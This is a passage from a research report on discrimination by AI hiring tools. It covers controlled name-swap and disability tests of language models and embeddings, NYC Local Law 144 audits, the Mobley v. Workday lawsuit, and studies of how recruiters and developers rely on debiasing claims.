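| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | Not significant | 11.7% | 0.68 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | Not significant | 7.4% | Not significant |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 0.67 for Black names | 2.3% | 0.18 for women |

Even when the average gap is zero, many candidates can miss interviews because of their names. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, but 1,382 of those favoured the White name and 1,421 the Black name, so they almost cancelled out. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) proposes a measure for embedding-based screening that would detect this. It calculates how much the shortlist changes when the names change, even if no group loses places overall.

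Percentage-point gaps also mean different things at different pass rates. GPT-3.5-turbo passed 91% of candidates, so its gap is between pass rates of about 92% and 90%, an impact ratio of 0.98. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the ratio was about 0.67. Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap exceeds the 1.6 points for human employers, but this comparison is of little use without the pass rates. Claude 3 Haiku passed only 25% of candidates, and its 5.80-point gap means that about 28% of women and 22% of men passed. That ratio, about 0.79, would narrowly fail the four-fifths rule.

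### Why the two results may differ

Wilson and Caliskan found that embedding models mostly favoured White and male names, while Gao and colleagues found nearly the opposite for recent language models. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results.

The models performed different tasks. An embedding model only produces numbers for comparison, whereas a language model answering yes or no can identify the task as a hiring decision. The name may then directly influence its answer, for or against the candidate.

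The models were also trained differently. Developers use post-training to teach chat models what counts as a good answer, often including how to treat people of different groups. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training has moved models from favouring White names to favouring Black ones, and more recently towards neutrality. The embedding models' additional training mostly taught them to place matching texts close together, which doesn't require treating names equally. This difference in training is probably the most persuasive explanation, but neither experiment tested it.

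A third possibility is the age of the models. Wilson and Caliskan tested models built on a 2023 language model, and the only 2023 model in the later experiment also favoured White and male names. But a single model is weak evidence about models of that age in general.

The choice of names could reverse the direction of the measured bias, as Wilson and Caliskan showed with their own data, but it seems less likely to explain this disagreement. Gao and colleagues used established lists of Black and White names without matching them for frequency. The White names were probably more common, which should have helped White candidates.

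Finally, the CVs differed. Wilson and Caliskan used long texts by real applicants, and Gao and colleagues used short, structured profiles for entry-level jobs.

Testing both kinds of model on the same CVs, names and vacancies would help separate these explanations. For now, an employer can't use the recent results for chat models to show that an embedding-based tool is fair, or the 2024 result to show that a current embedding model favours White men. Neither experiment covers age or disability.

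Averages over both sexes can also hide discrimination against one sex within a racial group. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Jiafu An and colleagues of more than 360,000 CVs, in which leading language models gave Black men lower scores but favoured Black women. A test that compared only Black with White names could have found no gap.

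### Real applications for teaching jobs

Real applications make a test more realistic but take more work to alter. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used 801 applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a CV and a recorded interview. Eight language models rated the applicants from 1 to 5.

The researchers first compared the ratings that one of the models, GPT-3.5, gave the real applicants. If only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. If a 4 was enough, White applicants passed more often, and if a 3 was enough, the rates were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, and the groups might have differed in their qualifications, so the comparison could not show whether the model was biased.

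They then made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and replaced the applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities. They also removed details that could contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. In most cases, the models recognised the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time.

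On average, the models rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. The racial differences were smaller in the two models from Mistral. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, told the model to follow US anti-discrimination guidance, or left out the interviews. It also persisted when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

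A version of GPT-3.5 favoured Black applicants and women in the test by Gaebler and colleagues, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names and men in the test by Gao and colleagues. Gaebler and colleagues used a version from 2024, which is consistent with a change between generations. But the tasks also differed, and a preference in ratings of teachers may not carry over to other jobs.

The wording of the job advertisement can also affect how models score candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi asked six small open-weight models how strongly they would recommend a job to candidates who differed only in their stated gender or race. Advertisements with words like "competitive" and "dominant" lowered the scores for women, but these advertisements also had different job titles. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style" lowered the scores for non-White candidates, with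 the job titles unchanged. Karvonen and Marks also found that details about the employer could produce gaps that a simple prompt did not. A result for one advertisement may therefore not hold for another.

### A stronger CV that ranks lower

Names do not indicate disability, so tests of disability bias need a different signal. In early 2024, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare two versions of a computer science student's CV for a research job (*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, 2024). One version had four extra items related to disability: a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organisation. These should have made it the stronger CV.

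GPT-4 ranked the stronger CV first in only 15 of 60 trials. It never did so in the ten trials with items about autism, and did so once with items about deafness. For items about blindness and about disability in general, it did so in five of ten trials each. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 didn't penalise extra awards unrelated to disability.

The model's explanations contained some mistakes. It described the CV with the autism award as showing less leadership experience, although the additional award was for leadership. It also tended to describe the candidate's research as narrow or focused on diversity, although the research was the same in both CVs.

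A customised version of GPT-4, with instructions about disability and fair hiring, ranked the stronger CV first in 37 of 60 trials. Customisation raised the count from one to nine out of ten for deafness but left it at two for depression. GPT-4 also failed to declare a tie in three of ten comparisons between identical CVs. The experiment used one CV, one job and a model that newer ones have replaced, so the figures don't transfer to current tools. Still, the experiment shows a kind of harm that name-swapping would miss and that removing gender or race from an embedding would not address.

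### Bias in a summary

Some recruiters see an AI-written summary before they see the CV, and may not read the CV at all. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four language models write nearly a million summaries of artificial CVs, which carried names associated with eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three sentences of facts and a fourth that assessed the candidate's fit for the job.

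Changing the candidate's name had little effect on the facts in the models' output, but it sometimes changed the assessment. For one chief executive vacancy, a model's output credited the candidate with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and with "staff management" under a Black man's name. "Staff management" sounds more like experience the candidate already had.

Two of the same four models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10. When they read the CVs directly, some groups consistently scored higher than others. When they read only the assessment sentence, these differences almost disappeared, but individual scores became less stable. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the same candidate's scores under the eight names differed by at least two points in 14.0% of cases, compared with 5.4% when it read the CVs. Comparing only group averages would have missed this instability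 and made the assessment sentences look like an improvement.

Much of this instability has little to do with names, which mostly affected summaries that were already unstable. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name changed the assessment unusually strongly, rerunning the model with the same name did too.

The same question applies to the changed decisions that Gao and colleagues counted. They used the setting that makes a model choose its most likely answer each time, but Nghiem and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee identical results. Without repeated runs using the same names, it is impossible to tell how many of GPT-oss-120b's 2,803 changed decisions were due to the name. Embedding models normally give far more repeatable results, so this problem is less serious for them.

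### Which AI wrote the application?

A screening model can also give higher scores to applications written by particular AI models. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 language models write cover letters for the same 500 candidates, then had nine of those models score the letters from 1 to 10. When the scores were based on the letters alone, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate. Letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that people can run free on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below that average.

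The preference was much weaker when the evaluators also had the CV, and the best writers scored only 0.12 points above average. Some evaluators still favoured their own letters. In the worst combination of writers and evaluator, about two of 25 well-matched candidates lost their places to weaker candidates because of the model that wrote their letters.

The effect may be larger for CVs. Pagan and colleagues cite an experiment by Jiannan Xu and colleagues in which language models chose CVs they had generated over human-written equivalents 67% to 82% of the time. In simulations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted.

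The software an applicant uses is not a legally protected characteristic, but the writing style it produces becomes a proxy for age or income if older or poorer applicants are less likely to use the favoured models. Pagan and colleagues did not test this, but they found that evaluators rewarded letters for closeness in meaning to the advertisement, which cosine similarity also measures. A tool based on embeddings would therefore probably reward applicants whose AI model echoes the advertisement well, and removing gender from the embeddings would not change that.

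### Objections to swapping names

A distinctively Black first name may suggest that the applicant grew up in a poorer family, as well as suggesting race, so a model that reacts to the name may be reacting to class. This kind of objection is serious, because name frequency changed which race came out ahead in Wilson and Caliskan's results.

A tool that marks down names common among poorer Black families disadvantages Black applicants even if class is the mechanism. Researchers can also test other explanations. Nghiem and colleagues found that a difference in length between two names had no effect on how often the assessment changed sharply. In seven of eight comparisons, pairs of names from different racial groups produced sharp changes more often than pairs from the same group. These results rule out name length as the explanation, but not class. Tests of other signals also help, such as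 the one by Karvonen and Marks, which used colleges instead of names.

Comparing two names also doesn't show whether the model raised one score or lowered the other. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) therefore included CVs with no name. Some models scored both men's and women's CVs below the nameless version, and others scored both above it. If a tool lowers the score of every named CV equally, comparing men with women will find no difference, but applicants whose names remain after redaction will still be at a disadvantage to those whose names were removed.

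The most important objection for debiased embeddings is that real applicants differ in much more than their names. As the results on redaction showed, a tool that never receives names or pronouns will pass any name-swapping test but can still penalise people for other traces of their group. In the teaching applications that Gaebler and colleagues studied, removing names, pronouns and other obvious signals hardly changed the differences in pass rates between the real groups. A classifier could still predict race and gender quite accurately from embeddings of the edited applications.

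Defenders of controlled tests can answer that they are meant only to show whether one signal changes a decision, and that they do this better than comparisons of real applicants, whose qualifications may differ. A failed test is therefore strong evidence of unequal treatment, but a pass is much weaker evidence of equal treatment, particularly for a debiased embedding, because names are among the first things its developers will have tried to neutralise.

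## What is known about discrimination by hiring tools in actual use?

Little is known about whether hiring tools in use discriminate, because the people who could measure it rarely publish anything about it. Most of the controlled tests in the last section used models that researchers can download or rent, but commercial screening tools are proprietary. Only the employer knows who applied, who passed and how well the recruits performed. Applicants often can't tell whether software or a person rejected them.

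Employers also have a legal reason not to test their tools for discrimination. An employer that measures its tool's impact ratio and gets 0.6 has created evidence for anyone who wants to sue. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the maximum fine for skipping New York City's compulsory audit at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more.

The available evidence comes mainly from the New York law, one audit done with a vendor's cooperation, a few field studies and a lawsuit against the software company Workday. None of it isolates the effect of debiasing an embedding.

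### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in an employment decision. The city began enforcing it in July 2023.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that phrase narrowly. It applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. One of the rule's examples of output is a ranking of candidates by how well their cover letters match the job description, which is a typical use of embeddings. An employer that treats the score as one of several equal factors is not covered, even if another employer using the same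 product is.

The department's question-and-answer guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), adds that the law doesn't apply when an employer scans a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't yet applied for a specific position. A system that embeds stored CVs and searches them for each new vacancy may therefore escape the audit, even though the embedding matters most at this stage.

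A covered employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but the audit does not include age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio. According to the guide, the law also requires no particular action after a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply.

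The rule illustrates the calculation with an invented audit of a CV-screening tool. The tool passes 48% of men and 47% of women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.98. Some combinations of race and sex have lower ratios, including 0.81 for Black men and 0.79 for Native American women, the only ratio below 0.8 in the example. But there are only 17 Native American women, of whom seven passed. If one more had passed, their ratio would have been 0.90.

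The rule also lets an auditor omit the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Native American women are 0.7% of the applicants in the example, so the auditor could omit the only ratio below 0.8. The auditor would still have to publish the group's size and selection rate, which a determined reader could use to calculate the ratio.

### A measure that suits debiased embeddings

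For tools that produce scores instead of a pass or fail, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each share by the highest share.

Few employers shortlist half of their applicants, and a tool can appear to treat two groups equally at the median but select from them very unequally near the top. In the earlier example, where two groups had the same average score but different spreads, the city's formula gives an impact ratio of 1.00 because half of each group scores above the common median. With a high cut-off, the actual ratio was 0.48.

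Linear erasure can leave exactly this pattern. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, a tool that ranks people by a linear score from embeddings treated this way will almost automatically do well on the city's measure.

Before the law took effect, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) used a range of theoretical examples to compare the median measure with an earlier proposal based on average scores. Their paper, *Local Law 144*, concluded that neither can reliably detect bias because both ignore differences elsewhere in the distribution of scores. They worked for Holistic AI, a company that sells these audits, so they were criticising a measure they would have to use.

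The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. In a system like ManpowerGroup's, an audit of the similarity scores alone would miss the effects of the keyword search and the distance rules.

### Few employers publish an audit

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

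The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the law's definition. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law. Their sample was mostly companies that recruit Cornell students, and employers of hourly workers may behave differently.

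The city did little to find out which was which. In June 2025 the department's commissioner at the time told a council committee that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had not had many complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

The lack of complaints was poor evidence of compliance. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the reviewers' calls to the city's 311 helpline about automated hiring tools never reached the department. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the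 same companies. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division, and lists automated decisions among the department's early priorities. It advises companies to inventory their automated employment tools.

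### What the published ratios show and hide

The fullest study of the audits is *Auditing the Audits* by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025). They spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

Of the audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparing applicants by race, alone or combined with sex. Gerchick and colleagues also counted each breakdown, such as the one by race, as a separate result, and 23% of these results contained a low ratio. In 41% of the results with low ratios, a group of non-White applicants passed at less than four-fifths of the rate of a White group. The other results with low ratios showed no clear pattern.

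Wright and colleagues had reported a much more favorable figure, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8, but the two studies counted different things. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, about 30 in each, so a small share of low ratios can be spread over a large share of audits. An audit that makes 30 comparisons, some between very small groups, will often produce a low ratio by chance, so the 53% doesn't mean that half of these tools discriminate.

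The tools with published audits may also be better than the rest. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8. Its reasons are unknown, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

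Missing demographic data are a bigger problem than a few absent reports. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, this information was missing for far more applicants than it was available for. The city doesn't allow auditors to infer the missing information.

Applicants whose sex is unknown can change the impact ratio substantially. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.8, and also assesses 100 people of unknown sex. If those 100 were all women and all failed, women's selection rate would be 40/200 = 0.20 and their impact ratio 0.40. If they all passed instead, women's selection rate would be 140/200 = 0.70, compared with 0.50 for men.

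Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for each group in the audits that disclosed how many people were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Employers publish these ratios to two decimal places, but they are still very uncertain even under this assumption.

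The data may not come from the employer that publishes the audit, either. The rule allows several employers to pool their records, even if they hire for different jobs and use different cut-offs, and readers usually can't tell how much data each one contributed. An employer with too few records can use test data instead, and 16% of the reports used it. Some of that testing could not have detected discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, and another in which the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

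### An audit with the vendor's cooperation

An auditor can learn more if the vendor shares its code. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), by Christo Wilson, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues, examined the code of pymetrics, a vendor that assesses candidates with games. Records from pymetrics were later used in the research on rejection by many employers at once.

For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the employer's successful staff from other people by how they played pymetrics' games. The company tested each model on a separate set of players whose sex and race it knew, and released only models that satisfied the four-fifths rule. The company passed the audit, which checked whether the code carried out this test correctly, whether the models used sex or race directly, and whether an error or deliberate manipulation could let a failing model through.

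The result is reassuring about pymetrics' procedure at that time, but it doesn't show that the tool had no adverse impact on applicants. The test used a fixed set of players, and the ratio would hold for a real vacancy only if the applicants resembled them. The auditors also didn't examine whether the games identify people who are good at the job, which an employer would have to argue if the tool's effects were challenged in court. Pymetrics paid for the study, and several pymetrics staff co-authored it.

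This kind of audit would suit debiased embeddings well, because someone with access to the code could check things that a table of impact ratios doesn't show: which information the method removes, whether training continues afterwards, and whether names reach the model by another route.

### Algorithms compared with recruiters

A tool with an impact ratio of 0.75 may still be an improvement if the recruiters it replaced had a ratio of 0.6. Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to publish that comparison. In a comment on the city's draft rules (*Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, 2023), one member of the public complained that recruiters give a CV about ten seconds and leave no record of why they rejected it. The complaint is partly fair, and some field studies do favour the algorithms.

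Bo Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* reports a randomised experiment with a CV-screening model at a company hiring for white-collar jobs. The model was trained on the company's past screening decisions. Candidates chosen by the model were 14% more likely than those chosen by recruiters to pass the interviews and receive an offer, and 18% more likely to accept one. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The gains came mostly from candidates with unusual backgrounds, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges and applicants without a referral.

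This result is surprising for a model trained on human decisions. Cowgill explains it by arguing that the recruiters were inconsistent as well as biased. They sometimes let an unconventional candidate through, more or less at random, and the model could learn from how those candidates did. Had the recruiters rejected all of them, the model would have had no such data and would have copied the bias. The experiment shows that a screener trained on biased records need not be worse than the people who made them, but it doesn't contradict the evidence on biased labels.

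*Hiring as Exploration* (2020), by Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, used a Fortune 500 company's records to compare its recruiters' choices with those of two kinds of model. A conventional model, which picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired, improved the hiring rate among those selected but chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had. The other model gave extra credit to applicants whose predicted chances were uncertain, so that the company could learn how people like them performed. It improved both the hiring rate and diversity. The study simulated the models' choices on past applications, so the researchers had to estimate how people whom the company never interviewed would have done.

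Software can also change how recruiters rate applicants. Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci ran two field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs. Evaluators working without AI scores rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when evaluators could see each applicant's score.

None of these studies tested debiased embeddings, but they suggest that an employer should record how its recruiters perform before installing a tool. Otherwise, it will have nothing to compare the tool with.

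### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports his claim that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. According to Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026), he alleges that it kept him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him.

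Workday argued that it could not be liable because it was not the employer. In July 2024 federal judge Rita Lin let the main claims go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting candidates. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, which left the claims of disparate impact. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim.

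The ruling of 22 June 2026 dealt with later additions to the suit. As Claims Journal reports in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Lin rejected the argument that California's discrimination law can't protect applicants outside the state. Her reason was that the alleged conduct took place at Workday's headquarters in California. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. She allowed a claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act that the software can reject people because of "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment history.

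All of these rulings decided only which claims could continue. After three years of litigation, the June ruling still left open whether the claims are true. Workday calls the allegations false and says that its tools don't make hiring decisions, that it tests them rigorously, and that the technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability".

The claim about employment gaps bears most directly on debiasing. Workday's statement could be accurate without answering that claim, because an employment gap is not a protected trait. The invented tool at the start of this report put women at a disadvantage in the same way. If the court has to decide whether Workday's software does something similar to disabled people, it will need to know how the software treats gaps and whether they predict performance. Evidence that a vendor's embeddings no longer reveal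 disability would not establish either.

According to Wright and colleagues, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled its first algorithmic hiring case in 2023, over a system that automatically screened out all older applicants. Debiasing an embedding has no effect on a simple rule like that. There are still few lawsuits over AI in hiring. Claims Journal attributes this to applicants not knowing when employers use AI, and to the difficulty of suing over new technology.

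### Which of these tools use debiased embeddings?

Outsiders cannot tell how many of the audited tools use debiased embeddings, or embeddings at all. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish selection rates or scoring rates, but not a description of the model, and Wright and colleagues found only three notices that mentioned the types of data the tool collected and used. An employer could therefore switch from ordinary to debiased embeddings without the change appearing in the public record.

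Comparing the same employer's audits from before and after such a switch would be the natural way to measure its effect. Gerchick and colleagues found 13 audit reports from 2023 that had a follow-up from 2024, but the reports lacked version numbers or other details that would show whether the tool had changed. Some of the 2024 reports seemed to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports. Others used newer data, or a mixture, so even a clear rise in an impact ratio could have come from different applicants.

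## Do users assume that a debiased system needs no further checking?

Suppose a developer applies linear erasure to embeddings until a linear probe can no longer predict applicants' sex, then labels them "debiased". A vendor builds a screening product on these embeddings and advertises it as free of gender bias. An employer buys the product and, because of that claim, never compares the selection rates of men and women. A recruiter then interviews whoever is at the top of the list. The developer's test result was correct, but it covered only one kind of probe, and the vendor, employer and recruiter all treated it as a finding about hiring decisions.

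People may drop checks they would otherwise have made once a debiasing method has passed a test. Interviews and experiments suggest that developers, employers and recruiters often check too little, but not that the word "debiased" is the reason. People can follow automated recommendations closely even when nobody has told them the tool is fair.

### A warning from the inventors of nullspace projection

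Ravfogel and colleagues wrote in the introduction to their 2020 paper that "blindly trusting strong claims" could have severe consequences for individuals. Near the end, they listed the limits of nullspace projection. It removes only linear information, and it needs plenty of training data from the same population as the people it will be used on, which they considered hard to get in practice. It may improve fairness measures such as equal selection rates, but they did not design it to guarantee fairness by those measures. They concluded that there are "no magic guarantees" and that the user still has to verify the result.

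Another passage in the same paper would be easy to quote out of context. The researchers write that a classifier's final layer cannot take the protected attribute into account after erasure, "ensuring fair classification". In the next sentence, they add that fairness in this sense doesn't generally correspond to other fairness measures.

Their own results show that the distinction matters. When a classifier sorted tweets into happy and sad, with African-American English making up half of each category, erasure reduced the gap in true positive rate between dialect groups only from 0.19 to 0.16. On BERT embeddings of the biographies, it roughly halved the gap between women and men, from 0.184 to 0.095. When Zhu, Stureborg and Fain later applied the method to BERT embeddings of the same biographies, the gap fell by only about a quarter.

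Later papers on erasure also contain cautions, such as Belrose and colleagues' doubts about nonlinear probes and He and colleagues' proof about single occupations. A specialist can learn from these papers what a method fails to remove, but an employer comparing products is unlikely to read them.

### Developers and fairness toolkits

Developers can reduce bias with a fairness toolkit, a free software package with ready-made methods for measuring and reducing it. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 practitioners try two toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, for the first time. All 11 had come across fairness problems at work. Before the session, each built a model to predict which pupils at Portuguese secondary schools needed extra tutoring.

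Nine of the practitioners assumed that sex was a sensitive feature. Seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring features such as sex or address, and none of the seven considered whether the remaining features might be proxies. They seem to have already had the idea that this would make the model fair, since it came up while they were preparing the data.

The toolkits did influence other choices. Of the seven practitioners who first set up the task as predicting a number, five switched to sorting pupils into categories because the toolkits supported that better. Most copied code directly from the toolkits' examples. One felt uncomfortable because it was hard to see what Fairlearn was doing to the data, but relaxed after seeing its dashboard of charts. A dashboard can reassure people before they have looked for problems, even though it can also make problems easier to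 find.

Deng and colleagues also ran an online survey, which suggests that many practitioners have little time or support for this work. Fourteen of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness.

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, give mixed support to the worry that users will drop checks. They interviewed 30 practitioners about how they would develop a model. Some already knew a fairness toolkit, and the others described their approach before and after a tutorial on one. The toolkits made practitioners more aware of unfairness in a model's outputs and more likely to use methods for measuring and reducing it, so they led to checks that might not have happened otherwise.

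However, the toolkits did not affect whether practitioners thought about wider questions of harm, such as whether anyone should build the system at all. They could also encourage a "checkbox culture", in which practitioners applied the methods without thinking about their limits. Balayn and colleagues found that training and employers' incentives also mattered, so a better toolkit alone would probably not solve the problem. Neither study involved hiring or debiased embeddings, but a developer who downloads debiased embeddings has even less reason to think about how they work than one who runs the debiasing method themselves.

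### What vendors tell employers

Employers usually learn about a tool's fairness from the company selling it. Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 vendors in April 2019. Fifteen of the vendors mentioned bias, though some meant bias in human recruiters. Seven discussed legal compliance or how their own assessments affected different groups. PredictiveHire wrote on its website that "AI bias is testable, hence fixable." Knockri, which analysed video interviews, called its AI "unbiased" because of its "full spectrum database".

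Two vendors, HireVue and pymetrics, explained their approach in detail. They tested a model's selection rates and, if the rates differed too much between groups, removed or reduced the weight of features closely correlated with a protected attribute, then tested it again. This explanation is more informative than calling a product unbiased, but the test result holds only if the real applicants resemble the people in the test.

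Equal selection rates can also hide a difference in accuracy. A tool might pass 30% of both men and women, but choose the best men and pick the women almost at random. Raghavan and colleagues argue that vendors have little incentive to look for this problem because US law emphasizes selection rates so heavily.

Even users who understand what "debiased" means may skip a check, because the law can stop requiring it once a tool passes a bias test. Under federal guidelines from 1978, an employer has to validate only those selection procedures that have a disparate impact. Validation means showing that a procedure measures something relevant to the job. A vendor that adjusts its tool to satisfy the four-fifths rule therefore also removes the employer's legal need to show that the tool identifies good workers. Employers may still ask for that evidence, but in 2019 most vendors' websites did not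 make clear whether they had validated their assessments.

The websites may have changed since 2019, and these vendors assessed people with questions, games and videos instead of embedding their CVs. But vendors still make broad claims. Workday, for example, recently defended its software by saying that it looks only at job qualifications and not protected traits.

Vendors' claims don't show whether employers believe them. The ICO found that many employers had not fully assessed the fairness of their recruitment. Those employers may have wrongly trusted vendors, but they could equally have lacked time or expertise, or feared creating evidence for a lawsuit.

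### Recruiters who feel in control

Some recruiters believe AI reduces bias. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals who had used generative AI in hiring. A director of recruitment hoped AI would help him overcome his recruiters' biases. A chief executive had not wanted to hire one applicant because somebody on her team already knew the person. She changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who then did very well on take-home assignments. She thought it very important that ChatGPT was "not biased". ChatGPT may have corrected her judgement in that case, but one good hire doesn't show how it treats women or older people.

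The recruiters overwhelmingly felt in control of hiring decisions, but some described handing over much of the work. One used an AI filter for initial screening and saw no need to double-check whom it removed. Another said she could "almost blindly" send the 15% of candidates approved by an AI agent on to an interview. A third passed AI summaries of interviews to hiring managers and said that people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

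Surati and colleagues contacted 560 people through LinkedIn and interviewed 19, so the group may not be typical. Many of the interviewees' tools were chatbots or note-takers, not systems that rank CVs by embeddings. The recruiter who didn't double-check the filter said she trusted its output, but didn't say it had passed a test for bias.

Recruiters in an earlier study were more sceptical. For *Finding the Magic Sauce*, Lashkari and Cheng (2023) interviewed ten people who made hiring decisions in the technology industry. The interviewees worried about incorrect recommendations, inaccurate data, biased models and losing good candidates, and some said they would check a tool's recommendations by hand. Six of the ten worked for companies that sell HR technology and services, so they may have known more than most recruiters about what can go wrong. The interviewers had also asked the interviewees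 directly about risks.

People who express scepticism about AI in an interview may still rely on it at work. Glazko and colleagues cite research in which experienced recruiters who had expressed doubts about AI could still accept its advice, even when its recommendations were inconsistent.

### People choosing candidates with a biased AI

The best evidence on what people do with biased recommendations comes from an experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025). They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people in the US, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

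For each decision, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two qualified candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers excluded decisions in which he was chosen. In the remaining decisions, participants therefore chose either two White candidates and one non-White candidate, or the reverse. All the candidates had men's names, and their CVs also signalled race or ethnicity through membership of organisations such as a Black student union.

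Eight of the 16 occupations were high-paid, such as construction manager, and eight were low-paid, such as housekeeper. Each participant made the first decision without AI and the other three with simulated AI recommendations, which were balanced, moderately biased or completely one-sided. To make the moderate bias realistic, the researchers ranked CVs with the three embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had tested, and measured how strongly the top 10% favoured White candidates. They also reversed that bias for some participants.

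The table shows how often the AI favoured White candidates, and the estimated probability that participants did so.

| AI recommendations | AI, high-paid jobs | Participants, high-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | Participants, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately favour non-White candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
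| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Only non-White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

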